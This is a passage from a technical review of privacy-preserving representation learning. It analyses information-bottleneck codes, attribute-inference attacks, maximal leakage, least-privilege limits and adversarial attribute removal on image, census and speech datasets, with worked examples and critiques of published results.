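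For comparison, the attacker in the study reached an AUC of 0.943 against an encoder trained without any privacy term. Adding noise to the code during training reduced the attacker's AUC to 0.871. A random projection to 120 dimensions lowered it to 0.762 but also lowered the task AUC to 0.823.

Another experiment varied how many training steps the attacker and the task classifier took before each encoder update. The attacker's AUC was 0.891 with no steps, 0.531 with two (the default) and 0.508 with ten. In the published algorithm, both classifiers keep their random initial weights when there are no steps, so the encoder gets no useful feedback about what an attacker can infer.

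This last result shows that limiting the code to 120 coordinates and applying a divergence penalty of weight 0.01 did not hide the private attribute. The input had 6.5 times as many coordinates as the code, but this ratio does not measure the reduction in bits. Alsulaimawi and Liu conclude that compression is "necessary but not sufficient". The experiment supports "not sufficient", but it does not test "necessary" because it has no uncompressed code for comparison. It also does not test a strong penalty, because the weight was 0.01 throughout.

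### When the task gives the private attribute away

A stronger penalty would not have helped on this benchmark. The private attribute is whether the sum of two digits is even, so a code that identifies the sum reveals the attribute completely. Alsulaimawi and Liu nevertheless describe the sum and its parity as independent.

The mistake affects the paper's privacy bound. In this setting, users release the true task labels along with the codes, and the bound adds a term for what those labels reveal. The paper sets this term to zero for the digits. If all digits are equally likely, half of the sums are even, and the codes and labels together reveal the full 1 bit about parity.

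The codes alone also cannot be as good as the two AUC values suggest. The sum determines the parity, so the best attacker predicts parity at least as accurately as the best task decoder predicts the sum. When even and odd are equally common, the best attacker's AUC is at least as high as its accuracy. So if 0.531 is the best possible AUC, no decoder can predict the sum correctly more than 53.1% of the time.

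The averaging method may explain how the task AUC can still be 0.978. The study does not report how it averaged the AUC over the 19 possible sums, but a common method measures how well the code separates each sum from all the others and averages the results. This score can be high even if the code never determines which of two neighbouring sums is correct.

For example, suppose the digits are uniformly distributed and the code shows only which of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on up to {16, 17} contains the sum, with 18 by itself. Each pair has one even and one odd member, and their probabilities differ by only 1 in 100. Of the 100 combinations of digits, 9 add up to 8 and 10 add up to 9.

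To score the sum 8 against the rest, compare it with the other 91 combinations. The code ranks 81 of them below it and cannot separate the 10 that add up to 9. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (81 + 5)/91 = 0.945. The other sums give similar or higher values:

| | Pair code |
|---|---|
| Average AUC for the sum | 0.97 |
| Correctly named sums | 55% |
| Attacker's AUC for parity | 0.57 |
| Attacker's accuracy for parity | 55% |
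| Leakage about parity | 0.02 bits |

The pair code nearly hides parity and has an excellent task AUC, but it gives the correct sum only about 55% of the time. These results are calculated for a hypothetical code. The study does not show that its encoder learned anything similar or report how often the sum was right. Its attacker may also have missed information about parity, since the paper acknowledges that a larger attacker might find more.

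The effect of the code's dimension is hard to interpret for the same reason. A larger code may have leaked more about parity simply because it identified the sum better. If we assume that each attacker's AUC is the best possible, the limit on the share of sums named correctly rises from 50.8% at 40 coordinates to 61.2% at 200.

The same problem appears in a test of how correlation between the two attributes affects the system. At a correlation of zero, which the study defines as independence, all four AUC values are identical to those from the digit sums, where the task determines the private attribute. According to the paper, the data for this test were synthetic and are described too briefly for others to replicate.

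The study's other two datasets do not have this flaw. On CelebA, the task was to detect smiling and the private attribute was gender. A code with 256 coordinates had a task AUC of 0.924 and an attacker's AUC of 0.547. On smartphone sensor data, the task was to recognise the activity, and the attacker tried to identify which of 30 people carried the phone. With 80 coordinates, the corresponding values were 0.891 and 0.523, and they changed by less than 0.01 when five clients trained separate encoders. Alsulaimawi and Liu report only one dimension for each of these datasets, so their evidence on dimension comes entirely from the digit sums.

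## What a useful code cannot hide

The limits derived so far are upper bounds on leakage. Leakage also has a lower bound, because a code that lets the server predict the task attribute lets an attacker infer private attributes correlated with it.

### What the task attribute gives away

Suppose the task attribute U and the private attribute S are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree for 80% of people. An attacker who learns U can guess that S has the same value and be right 80% of the time. The fundamental leakage I(S;U) is 1 − h(0.8) = 0.28 bits. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses "fundamental leakage" to mean the attacker's accuracy, which is 80% here.

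A code that identifies U without error leaks at least this much. If it leaves some uncertainty about U, the chain rule still gives a minimum:

I(S;Z) ≥ I(S;U) − H(U|Z)

This is because an attacker who has Z needs only H(U|Z) more bits to learn U. The prediction error in the VIB loss is on average at least H(U|Z), so a designer who knows I(S;U) can calculate a minimum for the code's leakage. With a prediction error of 0.1 bits, the code in the example leaks at least 0.18 bits about S.

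The same holds for accuracy. An attacker can run the task decoder and use its output as a guess of S. If the decoder is wrong for a share e of people, this guess is right for at least 0.8 − e of them. Every percentage point by which the attacker falls below 80% therefore means losing at least one percentage point of task accuracy.

Raising β usually costs more than this minimum. Nothing in the bottleneck objective refers to S, so suppose that the errors it causes are equally common for both values of S. The attacker's accuracy is then 0.8 − 0.6e. An encoder that recognises S in the photograph could choose its errors to hide it:

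| Task answers that are wrong | Attacker's accuracy, errors unrelated to S | Attacker's accuracy, errors chosen to hide S |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 74% | 70% |
| 20% | 68% | 60% |
| 30% | 62% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With errors unrelated to S, the attacker is reduced to guessing only when the code is useless for the task.

A task may reveal attributes that users don't expect. In LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs with yes-or-no labels, Stadler and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between the labels "attractive" and "male". Someone who agrees to an attractiveness rating therefore gives the server some evidence about their gender, although here that evidence improved the attacker's guesses only slightly. Stadler and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every attribute that a task reveals. They suggest that providers test the particularly sensitive ones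 and tell users the results.

### The largest gain over all attributes

A designer who does not know S may want a limit on the worst case. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines one called maximal leakage. The maximal leakage L is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the code can multiply an attacker's best success rate at guessing an attribute, where an attribute can be any deterministic or randomised function of the input.

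Nobody has to search through the attributes, because there is a formula:

L = log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x)

For each code value z, take the highest probability with which any input produces it, and add these up. Here are three small codes:

| Code | I(X;Z) in bits | Maximal leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a smile correctly, half of people smile | 1 | 1 |
| Same, but 11% of reports are wrong | 0.50 | 0.83 |
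| Flags one photograph in a thousand | 0.011 | 1 |

The last code shows how the two measures differ. Let S be the identity of the photograph, with all thousand equally likely. Without the code, an attacker guesses correctly once in a thousand times. With it, the attacker always identifies the flagged photograph and otherwise guesses among the other 999, so is correct twice in a thousand times on average. The gain is 1 bit because the success rate has doubled, but that rate is still only 0.2%.

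Maximal leakage is at least I(X;Z) and, as the example shows, can be much larger, so a penalty on I(X;Z) does not limit it. A codebook with K symbols limits maximal leakage to log₂ K bits.

*Estimation Efficiency Under Privacy Constraints* (2017) points out that a code can also leak information about an attribute without improving the best guess of it. Suppose one person in ten has an illness, and a code divides people into two equal groups in which 18% and 2% are ill. "Healthy" remains the best guess for everybody, so the gain for this attribute is zero, but the code leaks 0.06 bits about the illness. If all values of the attribute are equally likely, zero gain implies independence. Maximal leakage avoids the problem because it covers every attribute, including ones for which the two groups change the best guess.

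### The theorem of Stadler and colleagues

In computer security, the principle of least privilege requires that a program have only the access it needs for its job. Several machine learning papers have proposed a similar goal for codes, that they contain what the task needs "and nothing else". Stadler and colleagues turned this goal into a definition in which the attacker already knows the true task attribute, so that the fundamental leakage does not count against the code. A code meets the standard at level γ if, for any attribute the attacker wants to infer, also seeing the code multiplies the attacker's success rate by at most 2^γ.

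The theorem shows that if every task label has nonzero probability for every input, no code can meet the standard at level γ and also contain more than γ bits of information about the task. The same limit holds if utility is measured as the logarithm of the improvement in task accuracy. It applies to all codes, however the encoder was trained.

The proof is short:

1. The largest gain for an attacker who knows the label has a formula like the one for L, except that the maximum for each code value covers only the inputs that are possible given the label.
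2. If every label is possible for every input, then knowing the label rules out no input. The maximum covers the same inputs as before, and the largest gain equals L.
3. The task information I(U;Z) is at most L, by a version of the data-processing inequality for maximal leakage.

So the task information cannot exceed the attacker's largest gain.

A calculation with the smile detector shows what sort of attribute the theorem is about. Suppose the code correctly records whether a person is smiling, but the people who supplied the task labels got 1% of faces wrong. Among the faces labelled "smiling", 99% are smiling. Let S be 100 for faces that do not match their label and a random number from 1 to 99 for the others, so that each number from 1 to 100 has a probability of 1%.

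An attacker who knows only the label is right 1% of the time. With the code, the attacker can also see which faces do not match their label, and knows that each of those has the number 100. For the other faces, any guess from 1 to 99 has a 1 in 99 chance of being right. Overall, the attacker is right 2% of the time. This doubling is a gain of 1 bit, while the code contains 0.92 bits about the task. The theorem holds, but the attacker's success rate is low and the attribute is of no interest to anyone.

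If only one label in a thousand were wrong, a similar attribute would raise the attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, again a gain of 1 bit. With no wrong labels, the gain would disappear. The redundant information I(X;Z|U), however, falls smoothly, from 0.08 bits at 1% wrong labels to 0.01 bits at one in a thousand. The theorem does not conflict with the upper bound on leakage that combines the fundamental leakage and the redundant information, because that bound is an average in bits, while the theorem concerns the largest ratio of success rates.

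### The premises

How realistic the theorem is depends mainly on its assumption about uncertain labels. Stadler and colleagues defend this assumption for subjective attributes, such as emotions or smiles, and for labels with random mistakes. It is less plausible when the correct label is obvious. If no annotator would ever label a neat 0 as a 7, then the label rules out some inputs, and the second step of the proof fails. Stadler and colleagues leave open whether such data allow a better trade-off.

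The proof also assumes that inputs, labels and private attributes take finitely many values. Digital photographs satisfy this, and a designer can round an attribute such as height. Issa and colleagues extended maximal leakage to a large class of other variables, so the assumption is mostly for convenience.

The theorem has an exception when the input completely determines the label. The encoder can then compute the label and send only that, so an attacker who already knows the label gains nothing from the code. Kolchinsky and colleagues found this code to be optimal for every β strictly between 0 and 1. But if the phone can compute the label by itself, the server has nothing left to do. Stadler and colleagues prove that when labels are uncertain, a code that gives an attacker no gain beyond the label must be independent of the input.

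The most serious objection is that the theorem may rely on a contrived attribute, like the number from 1 to 100. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the attacker to attributes that a reasonable computation can identify might allow a better trade-off. But they object that such a code would no longer reveal "nothing else", as promised.

### A test with real attributes

Stadler and colleagues also tested whether ordinary attributes leak this much. They chose 12 attributes from LFWA+, used each in turn as the task and tried to infer the others. For each task, they trained a convolutional network to classify the images and used the output of its last hidden layer as the code. One attacker saw only the true task label, while the other also saw the code and used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The attackers trained on a fifth of the dataset, and the results are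 averages over five repetitions.

For every task, the code gave the attacker a larger gain on at least one real attribute than it gave on the task itself. The smile classifier's code helped the attacker infer whether a person was white, and the oval-face classifier's code revealed a lot about gender.

Stadler and colleagues then trained each network to hide the attribute that had leaked most, using gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training. That attribute leaked less, but another leaked more, and the gain for some attribute was again larger than the gain for the task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

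Similar results came from other networks and data. In a census dataset where the task was to predict income, the gain for two of the four private attributes exceeded the gain for income, even though the training method was designed to hide sensitive information. The pattern also appeared in 5.2 million hospital records from Texas.

These experiments show that leakage is not limited to contrived attributes, but comparing an attribute's gain with the task's is less informative than it looks. The gain is a ratio to the best guess without the code, so its maximum is lower for lopsided attributes. If 80% of people share a value, perfect knowledge gives a gain of only 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for a balanced binary attribute. An attribute can therefore easily exceed the task's gain when the task's label is lopsided. The highest of 11 noisy gains also tends to be an overestimate.

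The theorem also applies to VIB codes, but none of the networks used VIB. Ordinary training and gradient reversal do not penalise information about the input, so the experiments cannot show how much a strongly compressed code leaks about such attributes.

### Demanding zero leakage

If the private attribute is known in advance, a designer can instead require the code to be independent of it. This independence is perfect privacy, and it is possible more often than one might expect.

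In the example where U and S agree for 80% of people, suppose the photograph reveals both. The encoder can then use three symbols, "0", "1" and a blank. If a person's U and S differ, it sends U. If they agree, it sends U a quarter of the time and a blank otherwise. For each value of S, 20% of people get "0", 20% get "1" and 60% get a blank, so the code reveals nothing about S.

The server can determine U for 40% of people and must guess for the rest, so it is right 70% of the time. The code contains 0.4 bits about the task, and no code independent of S can contain more. Perfect privacy therefore means losing 0.6 of the task's 1 bit, although the fundamental leakage was only 0.28 bits.

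In *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, Rassouli and Gündüz (2017) studied when such codes exist. Observing a code value changes the probabilities of the inputs, and the code is independent of the private attribute S if none of these changes affects the probabilities of S. In their example with four inputs, the probability of the private attribute is 30%, 80%, 50% or 40% depending on the input, and 46.25% overall. One code value leaves only the first two inputs possible, with probabilities of 67.5% and 32.5%, so the probability of the private attribute is still 46.25%. The best code of this kind contains 0.91 of the 1.75 bits in the data.

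They prove that if the input takes more values than the private attribute S, there is always a code that reveals something about the input and nothing about S, though it may reveal nothing about the task. If the input and S are correlated Gaussian variables, no such code exists unless the encoder also receives S. The earlier Gaussian example, with inputs A and B, had such a code because A was independent of S and the encoder could drop B.

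*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* adds a task attribute and a limit on I(X;Z). A private code can then be useful if the probabilities of the inputs can change in a way that affects U but not S. Write P(S|X) and P(U|X) as matrices with one column per input. The condition is that some vector v satisfies

P(S|X) v = 0 and P(U|X) v ≠ 0

The condition printed in the paper is stricter, since it also requires v to be perpendicular to every vector that P(U|X) maps to zero. This must be a mistake, because the paper's own test example fails the stricter condition even though a useful private code exists for it.

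### Limiting the size of a private code

The limit on I(X;Z) matters only when it is below a critical rate. This rate is the smallest I(X;Z) among the codes that contain as much task information as possible while remaining independent of S. For the three-symbol code, it is 0.72 bits. If the limit is at least this high, linear programming finds the best code. A lower limit makes the code lose more task information than privacy alone requires.

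*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* presents an algorithm for this second case that alternately updates two tables, the probabilities of the code values and the encoder P(Z|X). A penalty grows when the tables are inconsistent or the code depends on S. Unlike the term for I(X;Z), the independence requirement has no weight to tune.

The paper proves that the algorithm converges and estimates how fast. The code it converges to only approximately satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, so it may not be the best code and may slightly violate independence. The proof assumes that every input has at least some fixed positive probability of producing every code value, which excludes deterministic encoders.

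The numerical experiments use one synthetic distribution, with four equally likely inputs and a two-symbol code. The inputs form two pairs, and the private attribute depends only on the pair. The task attribute has a probability of 40% or 20% in the first pair and 30% or 10% in the second. The paper compared its algorithm with three standard information bottleneck methods at a range of limits on I(X;Z).

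Leakage from the private codes stayed at zero to within numerical precision. Most codes from the standard methods revealed about as much about the private attribute as about the task. The private codes contained slightly less task information at the same I(X;Z), and the paper concludes that this loss is only moderate.

This conclusion depends heavily on the chosen distribution. The best private code assigns one symbol to the likelier member of each pair (40% and 30%) and a second symbol to the other two inputs. It contains 0.039 bits about the task, compared with 0.050 bits in the inputs, and its I(X;Z) is 1 bit, the critical rate. But this is also the best two-symbol code without any privacy requirement, so the requirement could not have reduced the task information at the critical rate. The code is also deterministic, so the convergence proof does not cover it.

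The task attribute also never has a probability above 40%, so the best prediction is always "no", with or without the code. The experiment shows that the algorithm can enforce independence in a small known distribution. For photographs, the table P(Z|X) would be far too large to write down, and the designer would have to use labelled examples to estimate how S depends on the photograph.

### Which users pay for hiding an attribute

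Other work gives limits that hold for any encoder and put the cost in terms of wrong answers. Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, consider a binary task and a binary private attribute. Let e₀ and e₁ be the shares of wrong task answers among people with S = 0 and S = 1, and let A be the best attacker's advantage. They prove that

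e₀ + e₁ ≥ ½ (√J − √A)²

as long as A is at most J. Here J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of the task attribute in the two groups, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 bit if they do not overlap. In the 80% example, J is 0.28. Hiding S completely then requires the two error rates to add up to at least 0.14, or 7% on average.

The true minimum is much higher. In *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, Zhang and colleagues give the bound Δ − 2RC × A, where Δ is the difference between the probabilities of U = 1 in the two groups (0.6 in the example), R limits the size of the code, and C limits how quickly the task classifier's output can change.

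The proof supports this bound for the sum e₀ + e₁, but the theorem as printed applies it to the overall error rate, which cannot be right. If U and S are identical and balanced, a constant code has A = 0 and Δ = 1, so the printed theorem would require an error rate of 1, but guessing has an error rate of 1/2.

A simpler argument gives a result that is at least as strong. An attacker can use the task classifier's output as a guess of S, so the shares of people for whom it predicts "1" can differ between the groups by at most A. The true shares differ by Δ, and only wrong answers can make up the difference. Therefore

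e₀ + e₁ ≥ Δ − A

With A = 0, the two error rates in the example must add up to at least 0.6, an average of 30%. The three-symbol code reaches this minimum. At A = 0.3, the error rates must still add up to at least 0.3, but the bound of Zhao and colleagues no longer applies.

The designer can choose how to divide the errors between the two groups. If the server reads every blank as "0", it is always right for people with S = 0 and wrong for 60% of those with S = 1. If it guesses at random for each blank, both groups have an error rate of 30%.

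This matters most if the private attribute is rare. Suppose only 1% of people have S = 1, while the task attribute is still 1 for 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. The fundamental leakage falls to only 0.01 bits, but the limit on e₀ + e₁ stays the same because it does not depend on how common S = 1 is. A code can hide S completely by getting 60% of the rare group's answers wrong and everyone else's right, which makes only 0.6% of all answers wrong. A designer who reports only overall accuracy would hardly notice these errors.

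### Measured trade-offs

Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods, not including VIB, on census data and on UTKFace. No method had both the lowest task error and the best protection. Methods that trained against an attacker did best overall, while methods based on differential privacy either lost a lot of accuracy or protected little.

Zhang and colleagues trained encoders to hide one attribute and also to withstand manipulated inputs. The table compares their results without privacy protection and with the strongest protection they tried:

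| Data and task | Private attribute | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Guessing without the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, grey hair | gender | 91% → 81% | 81% → 57% | 50% |
| Loans, ability to repay | race | 74% → 66% | 92% → 71% | 70% |
| Census, income | gender | 68% → 63% | 88% → 55% | 55% |
| Census, income | marital status | 71% → 59% | 70% → 57% | 56% |

Task accuracy was 5 to 12 percentage points lower when the attribute was hidden, which Zhang and colleagues take as confirmation of their theorem. But they lowered the weight on resisting manipulated inputs whenever they raised the weight on privacy, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

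Some of the loss may also be avoidable. One synthetic test used points on two circles side by side. The task was to tell which circle a point belonged to, and the private attribute was whether it lay in the upper or lower half. Protection reduced the attacker's accuracy from 99% to 55%, but task accuracy also fell, from 99% to 85%. The two attributes are independent here, so Δ is zero and no theorem requires any loss. A code containing only the circle label would have allowed perfect task accuracy without revealing anything about the private attribute.

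## Compressing everything or removing one named attribute

A designer who knows which private attribute an attacker wants, and has labels for it, can train the encoder to hide only that attribute. The bottleneck penalty requires neither the attribute's identity nor its labels, but it applies to all information the representation keeps about the input, including harmless information. Three related objectives differ in which information they remove.

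### Four objectives

The privacy funnel, which Makhdoumi and colleagues proposed in 2014, minimises the leakage I(S;Z) while keeping I(X;Z) above a set level. This suits someone who wants to publish data before knowing how others will use them. If colour is the private attribute, the funnel turns an image of a coloured digit into a code that hides the colour but keeps the shape, slant and thickness, which might identify the writer. The bottleneck would penalise keeping more of these details than the encoder needs to name the digit.

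Adversarial training keeps the task attribute and adds a simulated attacker. Song and Shmatikov write it as a game over the average of

γ log P(S|Z) − log P(U|Z)

Training adjusts the attacker network to raise this value, and the encoder and task classifier to lower it. With the best possible attacker, minimising it amounts to maximising I(U;Z) − γ I(S;Z).

Moyer and colleagues combined the two kinds of penalty in 2018:

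maximise I(U;Z) − β I(X;Z) − λ I(S;Z)

Since I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S), this is the same as

I(U;Z) − (β + λ) I(S;Z) − β I(X;Z|S)

Every bit about the input costs β, and a bit about the private attribute costs an extra λ. The same split works for the other objectives. The table leaves out the reward for task information:

| Objective to maximise | Labels needed | Effect of a bit about S | Effect of a bit about the rest of the input |
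|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck: I(U;Z) − β I(X;Z) | U | −β | −β |
| Privacy funnel: w I(X;Z) − I(S;Z) | S | w − 1 | +w |
| Adversarial: I(U;Z) − γ I(S;Z) | U and S | −γ | 0 |
| Combined | U and S | −(β + λ) | −β |

The last column covers attributes that an attacker may want but the designer did not list. The funnel rewards the encoder for keeping information about them, and adversarial training neither rewards nor penalises it. This fits the finding of Stadler and colleagues that hiding one attribute can expose another. Only the bottleneck and the combined objective discourage the encoder from keeping this information.

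Moyer and colleagues avoid the simulated attacker by using the upper bound on leakage with a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code and S. Their training loss is

prediction error + (β + λ) × divergence + λ × reconstruction error

Because the decoder receives S separately, the code does not have to contain it. The method therefore compresses everything a little harder and rewards the encoder for restoring information other than S. Song and Shmatikov print the reconstruction term with the opposite sign, which would reward bad reconstructions, but Razeghi and colleagues derive it correctly.

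### The complexity–leakage–utility model

Razeghi and colleagues place these methods in one frame, which uses limits instead of weights:

maximise I(U;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R₁ and I(S;Z) ≤ R₂

If R₂ is at least H(S), the second limit has no effect and the problem reduces to the information bottleneck. If the task is to reproduce the input (U = X) and R₁ is at least H(X), the problem becomes the privacy funnel. The same formulation covers a bottleneck with a deterministic encoder and the version that penalises redundant information directly.

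A separate limit on leakage about a named attribute adds a constraint only if that limit, R₂, is below the complexity limit R₁. By the data-processing inequality, a code cannot contain more information about the attribute than about its input. For a code to identify a digit, R₁ must be at least 3.32 bits, so a limit of 0.1 bits on information about the colour is an extra requirement. A code with only 0.05 bits about its input would already meet that limit.

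Razeghi and colleagues trained neural versions of the model with either this upper bound on leakage or an attacker network. With the upper bound, the weight on leakage also multiplies the divergence, so raising that weight compresses the whole code more, even if β is zero.

Razeghi and colleagues used the same coloured digits, CelebA faces and code dimensions as Atashin and colleagues. On CelebA, the task was to recognise gender and the private attribute was smiling, or the reverse. Most results are graphs, but one test shows what an attacker might try. The attacker assumes a colour, combines it with the code and rebuilds the image. If the code still contained the true colour, a wrong assumption should produce a worse image. Razeghi and colleagues conclude from the rebuilt digits that the attacker "cannot revise his belief" about the colour. They reach the same conclusion when the code has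 to reveal the colour and hide the digit.

This is fairly weak evidence of privacy. A decoder that learned to take the colour from its second input may ignore any trace of it in the code, while a classifier trained on pairs of codes and colours would be optimised to detect that trace. Razeghi and colleagues also estimated the leakage with the method from *MINE*, but that method can miss patterns too.

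### Gender classifiers that learn identity

Song and Shmatikov call it "overlearning" when a network learns to recognise attributes its task does not require, as their gender classifiers did with race and identity. To see whether training could prevent this, they compared adversarial training (γ = 1) with the combined objective (β = 0.01, λ = 0.0001).

At these weights, the penalty on a bit about the private attribute is only 1% higher than on any other bit. The second method is therefore mostly a test of compression, although the reconstruction term may also have affected training. All values in the table are percentages, and the three numbers in a cell are for ordinary codes, adversarial codes and the second method's codes, labelled "compressed".

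| Data | Task | Private attribute | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Guessing without the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | mortality risk | age group | 84.3 / 80.2 / 82.6 | 32.5 / 32.0 / 26.6 | 16.0 |
| UTKFace | gender | race | 90.4 / 90.2 / 88.2 | 62.2 / 53.3 / 53.3 | 42.5 |
| FaceScrub | gender | identity | 98.8 / 97.9 / 97.7 | 33.7 / 30.2 / 10.6 | 1.4 |
| Places365 | indoors or outdoors | type of scene | 91.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 31.0 / 12.6 / 2.3 | 1.4 |
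| PIPA | identity | whether two faces come from the same photo | 77.3 / 52.0 / 29.6 | 88.0 / 70.0 / 82.0 | 68.5 |

Compression did best on FaceScrub and Places365. It cut the attacker's accuracy on identity in FaceScrub by more than two thirds and brought accuracy on scene type in Places365 close to guessing, while task accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. In both cases the private attribute has hundreds of possible values, so an attacker needs many bits to identify the right one, while the task needs only about one bit. A limit on the total number of bits should help most in such cases. Race has only a few values, and on UTKFace compression protected it no better than adversarial training did and reduced task accuracy more.

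PIPA is the opposite case, because the task is to recognise one of 2,000 people, which can take up to 11 bits, while the private attribute has two values and takes at most one bit. Compression lost most of the task accuracy, and the attacker still did far better than guessing. Adversarial training kept more of the task accuracy and left the attacker less accurate, though it still lost a third of the task accuracy.

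The paper's claim that its tasks and private attributes are almost uncorrelated is wrong for some of these datasets. It reports a correlation of 0.044 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between gender and identity on FaceScrub. But every person in the dataset has one gender label, so identity determines gender and the correlation should be 1. The same applies to scene types, since each is either indoors or outdoors.

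Some leakage about identity was therefore unavoidable, but gender alone explains little of it. Knowing a two-valued attribute can at most double an attacker's best success rate, here from 1.42% to 2.84%. The attacker reached 10.61% on the compressed codes, so the codes still contained redundant information that helped to identify people.

The comparison has other limits. The compressed codes came from a noisy encoder with a different architecture, and the table shows each method at a single setting. Song and Shmatikov did not try compression on their two text datasets. On the Twitter posts, adversarial training lowered accuracy at predicting the author's age from 76.2% to 58.0%, while the attacker's accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%.

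### Stronger penalties and stronger attacks

Increasing the adversarial weight γ hurt task performance on FaceScrub and Twitter, while the attacker's accuracy fell slightly or stayed the same. On UTKFace and Yelp, the attacker became more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the simulated attacker may dominate the rest of the training.

Raising β lowered the attacker's accuracy for every model trained with the combined objective, but it could also stop a network from learning its task. Raising λ, the weight on the named attribute, was worse. On the health records, UTKFace and FaceScrub, the networks failed to learn the task and the attacker was as accurate as before. Song and Shmatikov explain that the reconstruction error came to dominate the loss, so the codes retained information about the input. A UTKFace image has 7,500 pixel values, and a loss dominated by reconstructing all of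 them does little to make the encoder compress.

The next test was the de-censoring attack, which converts a code into features that reveal the attribute more easily:

| Data and private attribute | Adversarial code: direct attack → de-censoring | Compressed code: direct attack → de-censoring |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, race | 53.3% → 59.4% | 53.3% → 54.3% |
| FaceScrub, identity | 30.2% → 40.4% | 10.6% → 16.4% |
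| Places365, type of scene | 12.6% → 19.7% | 2.3% → 3.1% |

The attack gained fewer percentage points on the compressed codes in every case. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the penalty on I(X;Z), which removes information about the input as a whole. An adversarially trained encoder can instead keep the attribute in a form that the adversary it was trained against cannot decode. On FaceScrub, the attack recovered identity from the converted adversarial codes more often than a direct attack did from ordinary codes.

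Compression still did not make the FaceScrub codes safe. In relative terms, the stronger attack raised accuracy by about half on the compressed codes and by about a third on the adversarial codes. By the theorem on success rates, 16.4% accuracy on the compressed codes implies that they contain at least 0.38 bits of information about identity. The minimum for the adversarial codes is 1.5 bits.

Adversarial training also protects only the layer where the designer applies it. Song and Shmatikov applied it to the last layer of the FaceScrub network and then reused the third convolutional layer to build an identity classifier. At γ = 1, this classifier was 5.6 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch. Applying adversarial training to the first layer prevented such reuse, but gender accuracy fell by 45 percentage points, to the level of guessing. This is a problem for split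 inference, because a phone with little computing power may have to send the output of an early layer.

### Attributes that nobody listed

In another experiment, Song and Shmatikov trained ordinary gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tried to infer race from the classifiers' codes for faces of four races. They were right 60.8% to 62.0% of the time, depending on the race used for training, which is almost the same as the 62.2% for a classifier trained on all four races. They conclude that attributes missing from the training data "cannot be censored using any known technique".

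This is correct for adversarial training. If every training face has the same race label, the simulated attacker can predict it perfectly without using the code, so hiding race does not improve the encoder's training objective. Data protection law requires organisations to disclose why they collect data. Song and Shmatikov argue that if nobody can list what a network has learned, regulators should focus on how organisations use it.

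The claim is too broad to cover the bottleneck, because its penalty does not use race labels. When the private attribute S never varies in the training data, I(S;Z) is zero and the combined objective reduces to I(U;Z) − β I(X;Z). A designer can train on this objective without listing private attributes.

Song and Shmatikov did not train compressed codes on a single race, so their results do not show whether the reply works in practice. The encoder may respond unpredictably to kinds of faces it has never seen, and a low average divergence on the training faces does not bound what the encoder reveals about these unseen kinds. The designer can check this by computing the divergence on unlabelled photographs of the people who will use the app.

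Song and Shmatikov also consider a more pessimistic possibility, that no set of features reveals a person's gender without also revealing their race or identity. They found that networks trained for gender and for identity developed similar features in their lower layers early in training. On FaceScrub, even the higher layers were similar. But the final gender prediction is such a feature, since a single binary value is far too little to identify one of 500 people reliably. Again, though, the phone may be unable to compute it.

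### Removing accents and gender from speech

Later work on speech has mostly tried to remove named attributes. *WavShape* (Baser, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights of Whisper, a large speech recognition model, fixed and trains a small network to convert its codes from 512 coordinates to 64. A second network estimates mutual information with the same formula as *MINE*, and these estimates guide the training.

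The general objective rewards information about the task and the input, and penalises information about named attributes. The input term makes it resemble the privacy funnel, although the paper describes its goal as compression. The experiments drop this term and maximise I(U;Z) − μ I(S;Z). Neither form penalises I(X;Z), so the only limit on what Z leaks about other private attributes is its smaller dimension, which without noise does not cap the number of bits Z can carry.

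Baser and colleagues tested the method on two collections of recordings:

| | Common Voice | VCTK |
|---|---|---|
| Task attribute | age | gender |
| Private attribute | gender | accent |
| Estimated leakage before → after | 0.400 → 0.075 | 0.416 → 0.071 |
| Reduction in leakage | 81% | 83% |
| Estimated task information after | 0.236 | 0.655 |
| Fall in the attacker's AUC | 25.8% | 38.4% |

According to the paper, the codes retained 97% of the task information. The leakage estimates are less reliable than the attack results, because the encoder learned to lower the same kind of estimate that the table reports. But even the attack results may leave substantial leakage. If the attacker on Common Voice started with a nearly perfect AUC, a fall of 25.8% would still leave it at about 0.74, well above chance.

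The baselines were the original codes, codes with added noise and the output of an untrained encoder. Baser and colleagues left out adversarial training because they think it gives no control over what it removes. But their method also trains an encoder against a network that tries to detect the private attribute, so adversarial training would have been the most informative baseline.

Removal is harder when the private attribute helps with the task. For example, a system that decides whether two recordings have the same speaker loses an easy way to reject many false matches if it cannot tell men from women. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) studied codes for this task in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, using English recordings of 11,209 Common Voice speakers. They trained the encoder without speaker labels to give similar codes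 to altered versions of the same recording.

A linear attacker inferred gender from the ordinary codes with 89.7% accuracy. Olijslager and colleagues then added simulated attackers for gender, age and accent, using gradient reversal. In this technique, the training signal that would help an attacker changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the attacker worse. The weight on the attackers had these effects:

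| Weight | AUC for recognising the same speaker | Gender accuracy, linear attacker | Gender accuracy, neural network attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 85.4% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 0.734 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 0.621 | 67.5% | 70.0% |

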